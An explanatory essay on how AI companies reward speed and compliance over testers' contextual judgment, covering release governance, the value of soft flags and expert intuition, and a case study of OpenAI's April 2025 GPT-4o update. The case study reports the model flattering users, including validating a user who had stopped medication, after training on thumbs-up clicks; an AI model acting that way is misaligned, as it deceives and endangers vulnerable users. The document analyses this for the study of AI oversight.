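# Incentives for speed and compliance over contextual judgment in AI organisations

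## Who decides that an AI system ships, and what staff are rewarded for

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on people to judge whether a system is good enough. Before a company releases a new version of a chatbot, staff test it and managers decide whether to go ahead. Once a system is in use, other people check its output case by case. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has marked as suspicious, or a loan officer reads an application that software has recommended refusing. Both groups sometimes have doubts that no measurement captures. According to the structural critique of AI organisations, employers reward fast release and complete paperwork more than attention to such doubts, so staff keep their doubts to themselves or managers disregard them, and decisions suffer.

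Whether that is right depends a good deal on how a release happens and what the people involved stand to gain or lose.

### How a model update reaches the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a routine update in detail. The company, which makes ChatGPT, published it after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that it had released despite some testers' unease.

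An update starts from a base model already trained on a large body of text. Staff train it further on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. Teams often test many small changes separately before combining them into one candidate. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so staff went through the checks every two or three months.

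Some of those checks are offline evaluations, in which staff run the candidate on stored questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation, without real users. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. A *proxy metric* is a number that an organisation tracks because it is easier to measure than the actual goal. For example, a coding test score is a proxy for how much the model will help programmers with their own work.

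Experienced model designers also talk to the candidate model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They look for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, and OpenAI acknowledges that they use "judgment and taste".

Safety evaluations carry more formal weight, because a bad result on some of them stops the launch. In spring 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used those results more to track overall progress than to block launches. Its most capable models, called frontier models, are also checked for whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and go through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

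If the candidate still looks promising, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. It might find that users of the new version click "thumbs up" more often than users of the old one. Managers then make the *release decision*, which is whether to make a model or an update available to users. They can roll the candidate out to everyone, send it back for more work or drop it. They have figures from the evaluations and the A/B test, and impressions from the designers. Until May 2025, those impressions were not formal grounds for blocking an update. OpenAI then promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative.

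### Who can stop a release

OpenAI does not name the people who decide on a routine update. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on risks of severe harm, does name them for frontier models. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff write a report on what the model can do and, if it is capable enough to need protections, a second report on those protections. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the protections too weak. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

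OpenAI's board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. Leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to the company's *Update on safety and security practices*.

These arrangements were changing in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now answer for separate risks, such as biological and cyber risk.

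Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk that its model adds when rivals' models already exist. In that case, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

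An ordinary tester can inform these decisions but cannot veto them. Both companies let employees report breaches of the safety policy, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation. These channels are better suited to reporting a broken rule than to raising a tester's concern that a model is not ready even though everyone followed the rules. Anthropic also circulates its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, which gives them another opportunity to raise such concerns.

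Safety staff can still slow a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a coming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. So a company can act on a worry before it has proof. But OpenAI already had tests, a threshold and a written rule for this kind of risk, whereas a tester who senses that a chatbot has become too eager to please has none of these to rely on.

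### How rewards reach staff

Two groups of staff matter to the critique. The first group builds and releases systems, and includes researchers, engineers, product managers and the designers who do the hands-on testing. The second group checks individual outputs. Its members, such as the radiologist and the loan officer, often work for an organisation that bought its system from someone else. Their characteristic power is the *override*, a decision to depart from what the system recommends. A loan officer overrides the software by approving an applicant it recommended refusing.

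An *incentive* is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing, including pay, promotion, praise and avoided blame. A bonus for launching before the end of the quarter is an obvious example, but most incentives are less direct.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running large online services, describes two kinds of team that work on the same product. Google judges product developers largely on how fast they deliver, so they want to push out new code. It judges reliability engineers on whether the service stays up, so they resist frequent change. Developers also know more about the effort that goes into new code, while reliability engineers know more about how the service behaves once it is live. As a result, the teams argue over how much to test and how long to try a release on a small share of traffic.

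Performance reviews and promotion favour work that a manager can point to. A launch has a date and usage figures, while a delay that prevented harm leaves little to show. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, wrote that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. That need not favour haste, since a good idea may be a better safety test. But OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his time there (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*), and new colleagues can probably recognise a shipped product more easily than a history of sound doubts.

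Equity, meaning shares in the company, is less closely tied to any one launch. Its value depends on the fortunes of the whole company, which a reckless launch can also damage, and one tester's doubt will rarely move the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion in shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). That August the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), carried a report that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, up from $500 billion in a similar sale the previous October. Pay can also be unconnected to particular launches. Anthropic's seven founders hold almost equal stakes under a philosophy of pay parity, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), though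 founders are not typical employees.

Fear of blame can also discourage staff from asking for a delay. Whoever asks for one is held responsible for the missed date, and if the concern proves unfounded, everyone can see the harm the delay did. When a release goes badly, the blame is spread among the many people who shared in the decision. People who check outputs can face a similar imbalance. A loan officer who wrongly overrides the software is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who follows a bad recommendation can point to the software.

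### The vocabulary of doubt

In a hypothetical example, a bank is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about loans. A tester asks it about missed payments and gets a correct but rather breezy answer. She knows that people who ask this are often close to losing their homes, and she thinks the tone will hurt them. She is using *contextual judgment*, which means deciding what an output or a test result means in a particular case, using knowledge that the rule or metric leaves out. She would like another week with the chatbot but has no failed test to show anyone. Her doubt is a *hesitation*, a doubt strong enough to make someone want to wait or look again but not yet backed by proof. A colleague agrees that the answer is breezy but thinks customers will not mind. The two have an *interpretive disagreement*, a disagreement about what agreed evidence means or whether it matters.

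The tester can tell the product manager, who could postpone the launch, or she can complain only to a friend. *Voice* means raising a concern with people who could act on it, and *silence* means knowingly withholding it from them. If she tells the manager, she raises a *soft flag*, a doubt reported to decision-makers without a measurement to support it.

Suppose the bank also requires a signed review of tone before every launch, and the reviewer ticks each box without reading the answers. That is still *process compliance*, which means completing the required steps and documents, whether or not they improve the decision. Suppose too that the bank's policy lets any tester halt a launch, but managers announce the date before testing begins and never move it. This is an example of *decoupling*, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results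 it intended.

### The critique in five premises

In these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI organisations reward speed and documented compliance more than contextual judgment.
2. Staff respond to those rewards.
3. Staff therefore voice fewer doubts, or decision-makers heed fewer of them.
4. Some of those doubts carry information that the metrics lack.
5. Decisions are therefore worse than they would be under other incentives.

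Any step of the argument can fail. An engineer who cares more about users than about a bonus may not respond to the reward, and a manager who asks every tester for worries may hear them whatever the bonus scheme. If testers' worries are mostly unfounded, little is lost when they stay silent. Even if the first four statements are true, the last does not necessarily follow. Doubts take time to investigate and many will be wrong, so a company that waited to resolve them all would keep real improvements from its users. The conclusion holds only if the benefit of hearing the good doubts outweighs the delay caused by the rest.

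Published policies give mixed evidence about what organisations reward, and they don't establish who gets promoted. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year that focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also provides for outside reviewers to judge the reasoning in its risk reports, but commits to this in fewer circumstances. OpenAI wants its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

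The critique is structural because it doesn't depend on bad intentions. Google's two teams can clash without anyone being reckless or timid, because each does what its own reviews reward. If Google replaced the people and kept the reviews, the clash would probably return. Google responded by giving both teams a shared measure to watch. They agree on how much the service may fail in a quarter, for instance 0.001% of requests, and releases continue until it reaches that limit. This works because software can count failed requests, but nobody has a comparable count of answers that strike a tester as subtly wrong. Google's case also suggests a limit to the critique, since a company can reward one group for speed and another for caution, and the result then depends on which group prevails.

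### Rival explanations

Poor decisions about AI systems may also come from a lack of expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that many still lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do responsible AI work well. A tester who has never learned to recognise unhealthy attachment to a chatbot will miss it under any bonus scheme, and the remedy would be training. This explanation overlaps with the one about incentives, because an organisation that withholds support is also showing what it values.

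People may also disagree about risk. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. Both companies employ specialists who have thought hard about these dangers. Likewise, a manager who overrules a tester may have listened carefully and judged the concern mistaken. An outsider who sees only the launch cannot tell whether the manager considered the concern or dismissed it. Where such disagreement is the cause, new incentives would change little. In practice, though, it is hard to separate disagreement from financial incentives. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of OpenAI's pause.

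Competition is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the critique, since it may be why companies reward speed at all. Anthropic describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival. If competition leaves companies no room to slow down, a company that changed its internal rewards on its own would only fall behind, and the remedy would have to bind the whole industry.

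The Astra delay suggests that AI companies have some room to slow down, since OpenAI did so while Anthropic said it had no need to pause. Competition for staff may even favour caution. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued to Axios that the company would have lost more researchers without the pause.

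## What contextual judgment is and when a doubt deserves weight

A company that can slow down still needs a reason to. The critique's fourth premise, that some doubts carry information the metrics lack, would be a reason if true. Testing it requires working out which doubts count as contextual judgment and how much a doubt should change a decision.

### The borders of contextual judgment

The bank's tester who worried that an answer about missed payments was too breezy was using contextual judgment, because she knew something about the people who ask that question. But a manager who hears only that someone is unhappy with a release can easily mistake this for taste, bias, moral objection or technical expertise.

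Taste is a preference that makes no claim about consequences. A tester who objects to exclamation marks because they irritate her is expressing taste, but she is using contextual judgment if she objects because patients will read them while waiting for biopsy results. The distinction is harder to draw when an experienced tester feels that a model's replies are wrong but cannot explain why. Her doubt may still be a judgment about the case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. When researchers questioned them about particular incidents, they found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

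Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Suppose an investigator testing fraud-detection software objects that it cleared thirty applications from a street where she uncovered a fraud ring last year. She has knowledge that the software lacks, but the new applicants may have nothing in common with the ring except the street. If she would object whatever the applications contained, her experience has biased her.

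A moral objection is a belief that an act is wrong, and a person can hold it whatever the results are. For example, a tester objects to a debt-collection chatbot that mentions debtors' children. She predicts that the messages will frighten people into paying money they need for food. That prediction is contextual judgment, and a trial could prove it wrong. She also thinks it is wrong to use anyone's children as leverage, even if nobody is frightened. The company may have excellent reasons to heed that moral objection, but managers can't use it to estimate how likely the harm is.

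Technical expertise is general knowledge of how a type of system behaves. An engineer may know that software for finding pneumonia on X-rays often does worse at hospitals whose images it was not trained on. A radiographer may know that her own hospital has just started using a portable scanner for its frailest patients. Neither fact alone is grounds for much alarm about a high accuracy score, but the two together are. Many good doubts combine both kinds of knowledge, so the distinction is useful mainly as a reminder that a qualified engineer may not know the local facts.

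Contextual judgment can also be wrong. The bank's tester might correctly identify who asks about missed payments but misjudge how they will take the answer.

### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

Two testers who disagree about a release may disagree about the facts or about how to interpret them. If one thinks a bank's chatbot is quoting last month's interest rate and the other thinks it is quoting this month's, they can check. An interpretive disagreement remains after they have checked. Suppose both accept that in 12 of 200 test conversations the chatbot encouraged a struggling customer to borrow more. One tester considers this a serious fault because those customers have the most to lose, while the other considers it a rare lapse of a kind that human staff also commit. They could estimate the rate better by testing another 200 conversations, but they would still have to decide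 whether 6% is too much.

Some apparent disagreements are only about words. LSE's *Book Review* (2022) of *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives the example of someone with an income of $10 million a year, whom different people might call wealthy, affluent or super-rich. Similarly, two testers may hold the same view of a fault even if one rates it "moderate" and the other "severe". Asking each whether they would release the model is a quick way to find out.

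Many disagreements about interpretation also contain a factual disagreement. If the worried tester would change her mind after learning that struggling customers ignore the chatbot's encouragement, her worry is partly a forecast, which the bank can test.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) offers a theory of how organisations should handle such disagreements. Part of the theory is "interpretive challenge", the ability to expose and test the assumptions, exclusions and value choices that turn an issue into a particular decision problem. People keep considering rival readings of the evidence until they know which differences matter. At the bank, someone might ask why the team is judging the average answer when the customers in most trouble are the ones at risk. Hill doubts that asking an AI model to argue the opposite case is enough, because its objections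 may rest on the same sources and framing as the original analysis. A better challenge may come from operational evidence, from the people affected or from someone who interpreted the issue independently.

Hill also describes how a doubt can disappear on its way to the person who decides. An analyst writes that an option performs best if demand stays high and a certain supplier stays available, and adds that confidence is moderate. After several rounds of summary, an executive reads that the analysis found the option optimal. Each summary may have been reasonable. A tester's "fine, provided nobody in distress relies on it" could become "fine" in the same way, without anyone intending to hide the warning.

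Organisations sometimes interpret market signals to protect decisions they have already made, which De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) call "motivated interpretation" in *Innovating with Generative AI*. These organisations fit weak bad news into their existing story about the product and make too much of good news. De Freitas and colleagues blame money already spent and internal politics, so they don't expect better data alone to solve the problem.

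Both accounts are theoretical. Hill proposes relationships for other researchers to test, while De Freitas and colleagues build on earlier studies of managers who persisted with failing products. Both also concern signals that arrive after launch. A manager who has already announced a launch date has a similar reason to interpret a tester's doubt in the product's favour, but this extends their argument. Hill also accepts that challenge has a drawback, since endless reframing can hold up a decision when delay does harm.

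### What a soft flag is worth

How much delay a doubt can justify depends on how often such doubts are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden defect, and testers raise a soft flag on 60% of the defective updates and 15% of the sound ones. Over 1,000 updates, these rates would give the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 60 | 40 | 100 |
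| Sound | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

Of the 195 flagged updates, 60 (about 31%) are defective. A flag therefore roughly triples the chance of a defect from the initial 10%, even though more than two-thirds of flags are false alarms. Among updates that testers don't flag, the chance falls to about 5%.

Suppose a delay would certainly catch the defect. The company pays for the delay every time but avoids the harm only about 31% of the time, so waiting is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 3.25 times the cost of the delay. If a week's delay costs $1 million, the company should wait when the defect would do more than about $3.25 million of damage. With no testers, the harm would have to exceed $10 million, and if testers had looked and raised nothing, about $20 million. The flag doesn't change the decision when the harm is very large or very small. A company facing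 $50 million of harm should wait regardless, and one facing $2 million should go ahead. If the extra week would find only half of the defects, the harm has to be more than about 6.5 times the cost of the delay to justify waiting after a flag.

A flag is useful because testers flag 60% of defective updates but only 15% of sound ones. If they flagged 60% of all updates, they would still flag 60 of the 100 defective ones, but also 540 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged update would then have a 10% chance of being defective, the same as before testing, so the flag would be worthless. A manager who remembers only the defects that testers caught would not notice this.

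Statisticians call the ratio of the two rates the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 60 to 15, or 4. Before the flag, the odds of a defect are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4 makes them 4 to 9, which is the same 31%. If a second tester of equal skill works independently and also raises a flag, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second tester is only repeating the first tester's worry, the estimate should stay near 31%.

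The same method applies to good test results. Suppose the flagged update scores well on a coding test, but the suspected defect is that the chatbot flatters people in distress. If 95% of updates pass the coding test whether or not they have that defect, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. About 57 of the 60 defective flagged updates pass, as do about 128 of the 135 sound ones, so the chance of a defect among those that pass is still 31%. If a different test can detect the flattery, so that only half of the defective updates pass it and 95% of the sound ones do, a pass lowers the estimate to about 19%. Before letting a good score reduce a doubt, a manager should ask how often a model with the suspected fault would have scored just as well.

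These rates are invented, and a company could learn its own only by recording testers' flags and comparing them with what happened later. Decades of research on human judgment suggest that the flags might be less accurate than the company hopes.

### The case for formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the models were more accurate in almost every case, even though the clinicians had more information.

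In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining data about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over informally, sometimes with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. Across 136 studies, they found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put its average advantage in accuracy at about 10%. By Kahneman and Klein's count of that review, the mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, human judges were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

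Inconsistency explains much of the gap. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how they weighed the scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It added no knowledge to the clinician's own, but it applied the same weights every time.

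Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this kind of scatter *noise*, meaning variability in judgments that ought to agree. Unlike bias, it has no consistent direction. Their best-known evidence comes from an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical policies. Kahneman explained the measure in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). It is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices, divided by the average of the two. Prices of $8,000 and $12,000, for example, differ by 40%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The insurance company's underwriters differed by a median of 55%, and its claims adjusters by 43%.

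Criminal sentences also depend on which judge hears the case. Sibony and Sunstein report in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* that, in one study, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

This is a serious objection to the critique of AI organisations. A tester who forms an overall impression of a new model is using the clinical method. Past results suggest that a formula combining the evaluation scores and the A/B results would do at least as well. Another tester, or the same tester on another day, might have formed a different impression. If so, rewarding staff for raising doubts rewards noise, and a company's preference for metrics may be improving its decisions.

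The worked example shows how much noise could matter. Suppose the testers use their judgment on only half of the updates and flag a random 30% of the rest. They would then flag 45% of the defective updates and 22.5% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2, and the chance of a defect after a flag falls to about 18%. The harm then has to be 5.5 times the cost of delay for waiting to be worthwhile.

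The objection, though, applies only to how people combine information. They can still supply information for a formula to combine. Grove and Meehl count an interviewer's ratings among the data that a mechanical procedure can use. Similarly, a company might keep testers' flags as one input to a formula and stop relying on anyone's overall impression.

Variation in judgment can also be useful. Kahneman himself said that diversity of opinion is desirable in many situations, according to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. An insurer wants the same price for the same risk, but a company testing a chatbot gains when its testers notice different things. The release decision is more like the insurer's price, in that consistency matters. Even there, Prospect's *Signal failure* raises the problem of what counts as the "signal" when people's judgments vary. The problem is greatest when disagreements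 are interpretive, because two testers who accept the same 6% may have no correct answer to converge on.

### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on most questions, including when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold and acted on it if it seemed likely to work.

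They set two conditions. The setting must contain valid cues, meaning that what the expert can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. By contrast, a trader can hardly use public information to identify an underpriced share, because the price would already reflect that information, so years of experience don't help.

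Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Skill in one task also doesn't carry over to related tasks, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

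*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) allows a rough check of these ideas. Nurses on four hospital units scored their worry about each of 3,185 patients from 0 to 4. On an ordinary day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. After a score of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6%, and after a 4 it was 5.8%. The likelihood ratios were 17.8 and 40.4, far higher than the 4 in the worked example. Independent reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating in 79% of the cases raised by nurses with more than a year's experience, against 68% for newer nurses. The nurses seem to meet both conditions, since they watch patients for hours and soon find out who gets worse.

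Nurses nearly always called a clinician when their worry rose, so their calls may have caused some of the transfers. The fourth premise also depends on worry adding information beyond the same patients' vital signs, which the study did not test.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing it. Family doctors and nurses in England examined 8,377 children with coughs and respiratory infections, and recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong for 20% of them. After the researchers allowed for symptoms, examination findings and other factors, the feeling did not predict admission to hospital or a return visit with worse symptoms. Only 78 children were admitted, however, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Clinicians who had the feeling still prescribed more antibiotics and referred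 more children to hospital.

Family doctors have less chance to learn than ward nurses, because they may see a child once and never hear what happened. Experience may matter among hospital doctors too. According to *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, hunches about serious bacterial infection in children were of limited use, especially when they came from trainees.

A weak hunch can still be worth acting on if the stakes are high. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors behind late hospital admission describes a study in which acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness in children, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. That is 23 alarms in total for each child helped. By the arithmetic in the worked example, acting is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 23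 times as bad as raising an alarm, and with a potentially fatal infection it may well be. Hospitals often accept this reasoning. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning systems often include a nurse's worry as grounds for calling for help when other signs look normal.

### Whether testers of new AI models meet the conditions

Testers of AI models probably meet the condition about cues for some faults. Flattery, evasiveness and a careless tone show up in conversation, and testers see the same kind of output that users will see. Other harms produce fewer cues. A chatbot that gradually leads lonely people to withdraw from their friends might seem merely warm during an afternoon of testing.

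De Freitas and colleagues argue that a working demonstration no longer reveals much about how risky deployment will be, because a model can give plausible answers to most questions almost immediately and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. This is another reason to distrust quick impressions, whether good or bad.

Testers' limited chance to learn is a bigger problem. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about five times a year. If one update in ten had a serious hidden defect, a tester who worked on every update would meet such a defect about once in two years. Klein's fire commanders had more than a decade of fires to draw on. In those two years the tester would also read thousands of individual replies and could become very good at noticing an odd one, but that is a different skill from predicting how a whole release will turn out.

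She also gets poor feedback. De Freitas and colleagues point out that reviews over-represent very happy and very unhappy customers, that early reviewers' preferences differ from those of later buyers, and that people who quietly stop using a product leave little evidence. If the company changes the model because of her doubt, she never learns what the original would have done. If it ignores her and nothing obvious goes wrong, she can't tell whether she was mistaken or the harm went unnoticed.

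The same shortage of cases would also make a good formula hard to build. According to Kahneman and Klein, building one requires confidence in the choice of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the expense and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. They think lending meets these requirements well enough to recommend replacing loan officers' judgment with algorithms. Releases of new models mostly don't meet them, because there are few releases, each model differs from the last and the worst defect may be one that nobody thought to measure. The studies that Meehl and Grove collected compare people with formulas that researchers had enough data to build, so they don't show that a formula would beat testers at this task.

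Kahneman and Klein also regard recognising that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. So when an experienced tester says that a model is behaving unlike its predecessors, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, her judgment that something is odd may be more reliable than her prediction of the damage it will do. Her doubt is a good reason to spend a few days looking for the cause, but a weaker reason to cancel the release. A manager should not give it more weight because she sounds certain.

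## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: testers' doubts against favourable metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had to decide how much weight to give testers' doubts about a new version of GPT-4o. It had done well in automated tests and with trial users, but some of the experienced staff who talked to it before launch thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

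OpenAI published its full account on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which appeared that November, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault.

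### How the model learned to flatter

The fault was *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to please users even when disagreement would serve them better. It came from how OpenAI trained the update. The score that guides reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the company's rules. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

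Those clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a man who asks whether he should leave a steady job to sell candles may well click thumbs-up on an enthusiastic reply and thumbs-down on one with questions about his savings. If thousands of users do the same, training on their clicks makes enthusiastic replies more likely.

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts.

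### The launch and the rollback

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran its "vibe check" and, according to one member, said that HH felt off.

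OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would probably do at least as well on that measure as an honest one. The good result showed that people liked HH but gave little reason to dismiss the testers' unease.

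OpenAI considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considers the biggest mistake to be putting evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the chatbot praised a user for speaking the truth so clearly after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions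 to reduce the flattery. It began the full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that had also been too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, but they do not attribute these to HH, which was in use for only about four days.

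### How clearly testers identified sycophancy

By OpenAI's account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, write that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

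Both accounts could be accurate. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests, and testers who complained about tone may have meant flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel before they describe the launch, but they don't date it. Self-interest and memory may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake, and ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a specific one. The employees were looking back months later, when the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and may have remembered their worries as more precise than they were.

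The difference matters because a manager can do little with "slightly off" except ask for more time, whereas staff could have quickly checked the claim "It flatters people". They could, for example, have given HH and its predecessor the same hundred bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. If the employees' version is right, the launch would be much harder to defend, because OpenAI had a specific fault to look for, a written rule against it and a quick way to test for it.

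### Return rates as a measure of success

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, oversaw the update. He had come from consumer technology companies and wanted figures on what users did. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because staff had judged their work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and that some asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

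OpenAI defends the return rate as a measure on the grounds that people return to a useful product. They often do, but the rate doesn't distinguish a student who comes back every evening for help with calculus, and is probably learning something, from a lonely man who comes back because the chatbot agrees with everything he says. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and studied another 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause, but either way a rising return rate doesn't show that users are better off.

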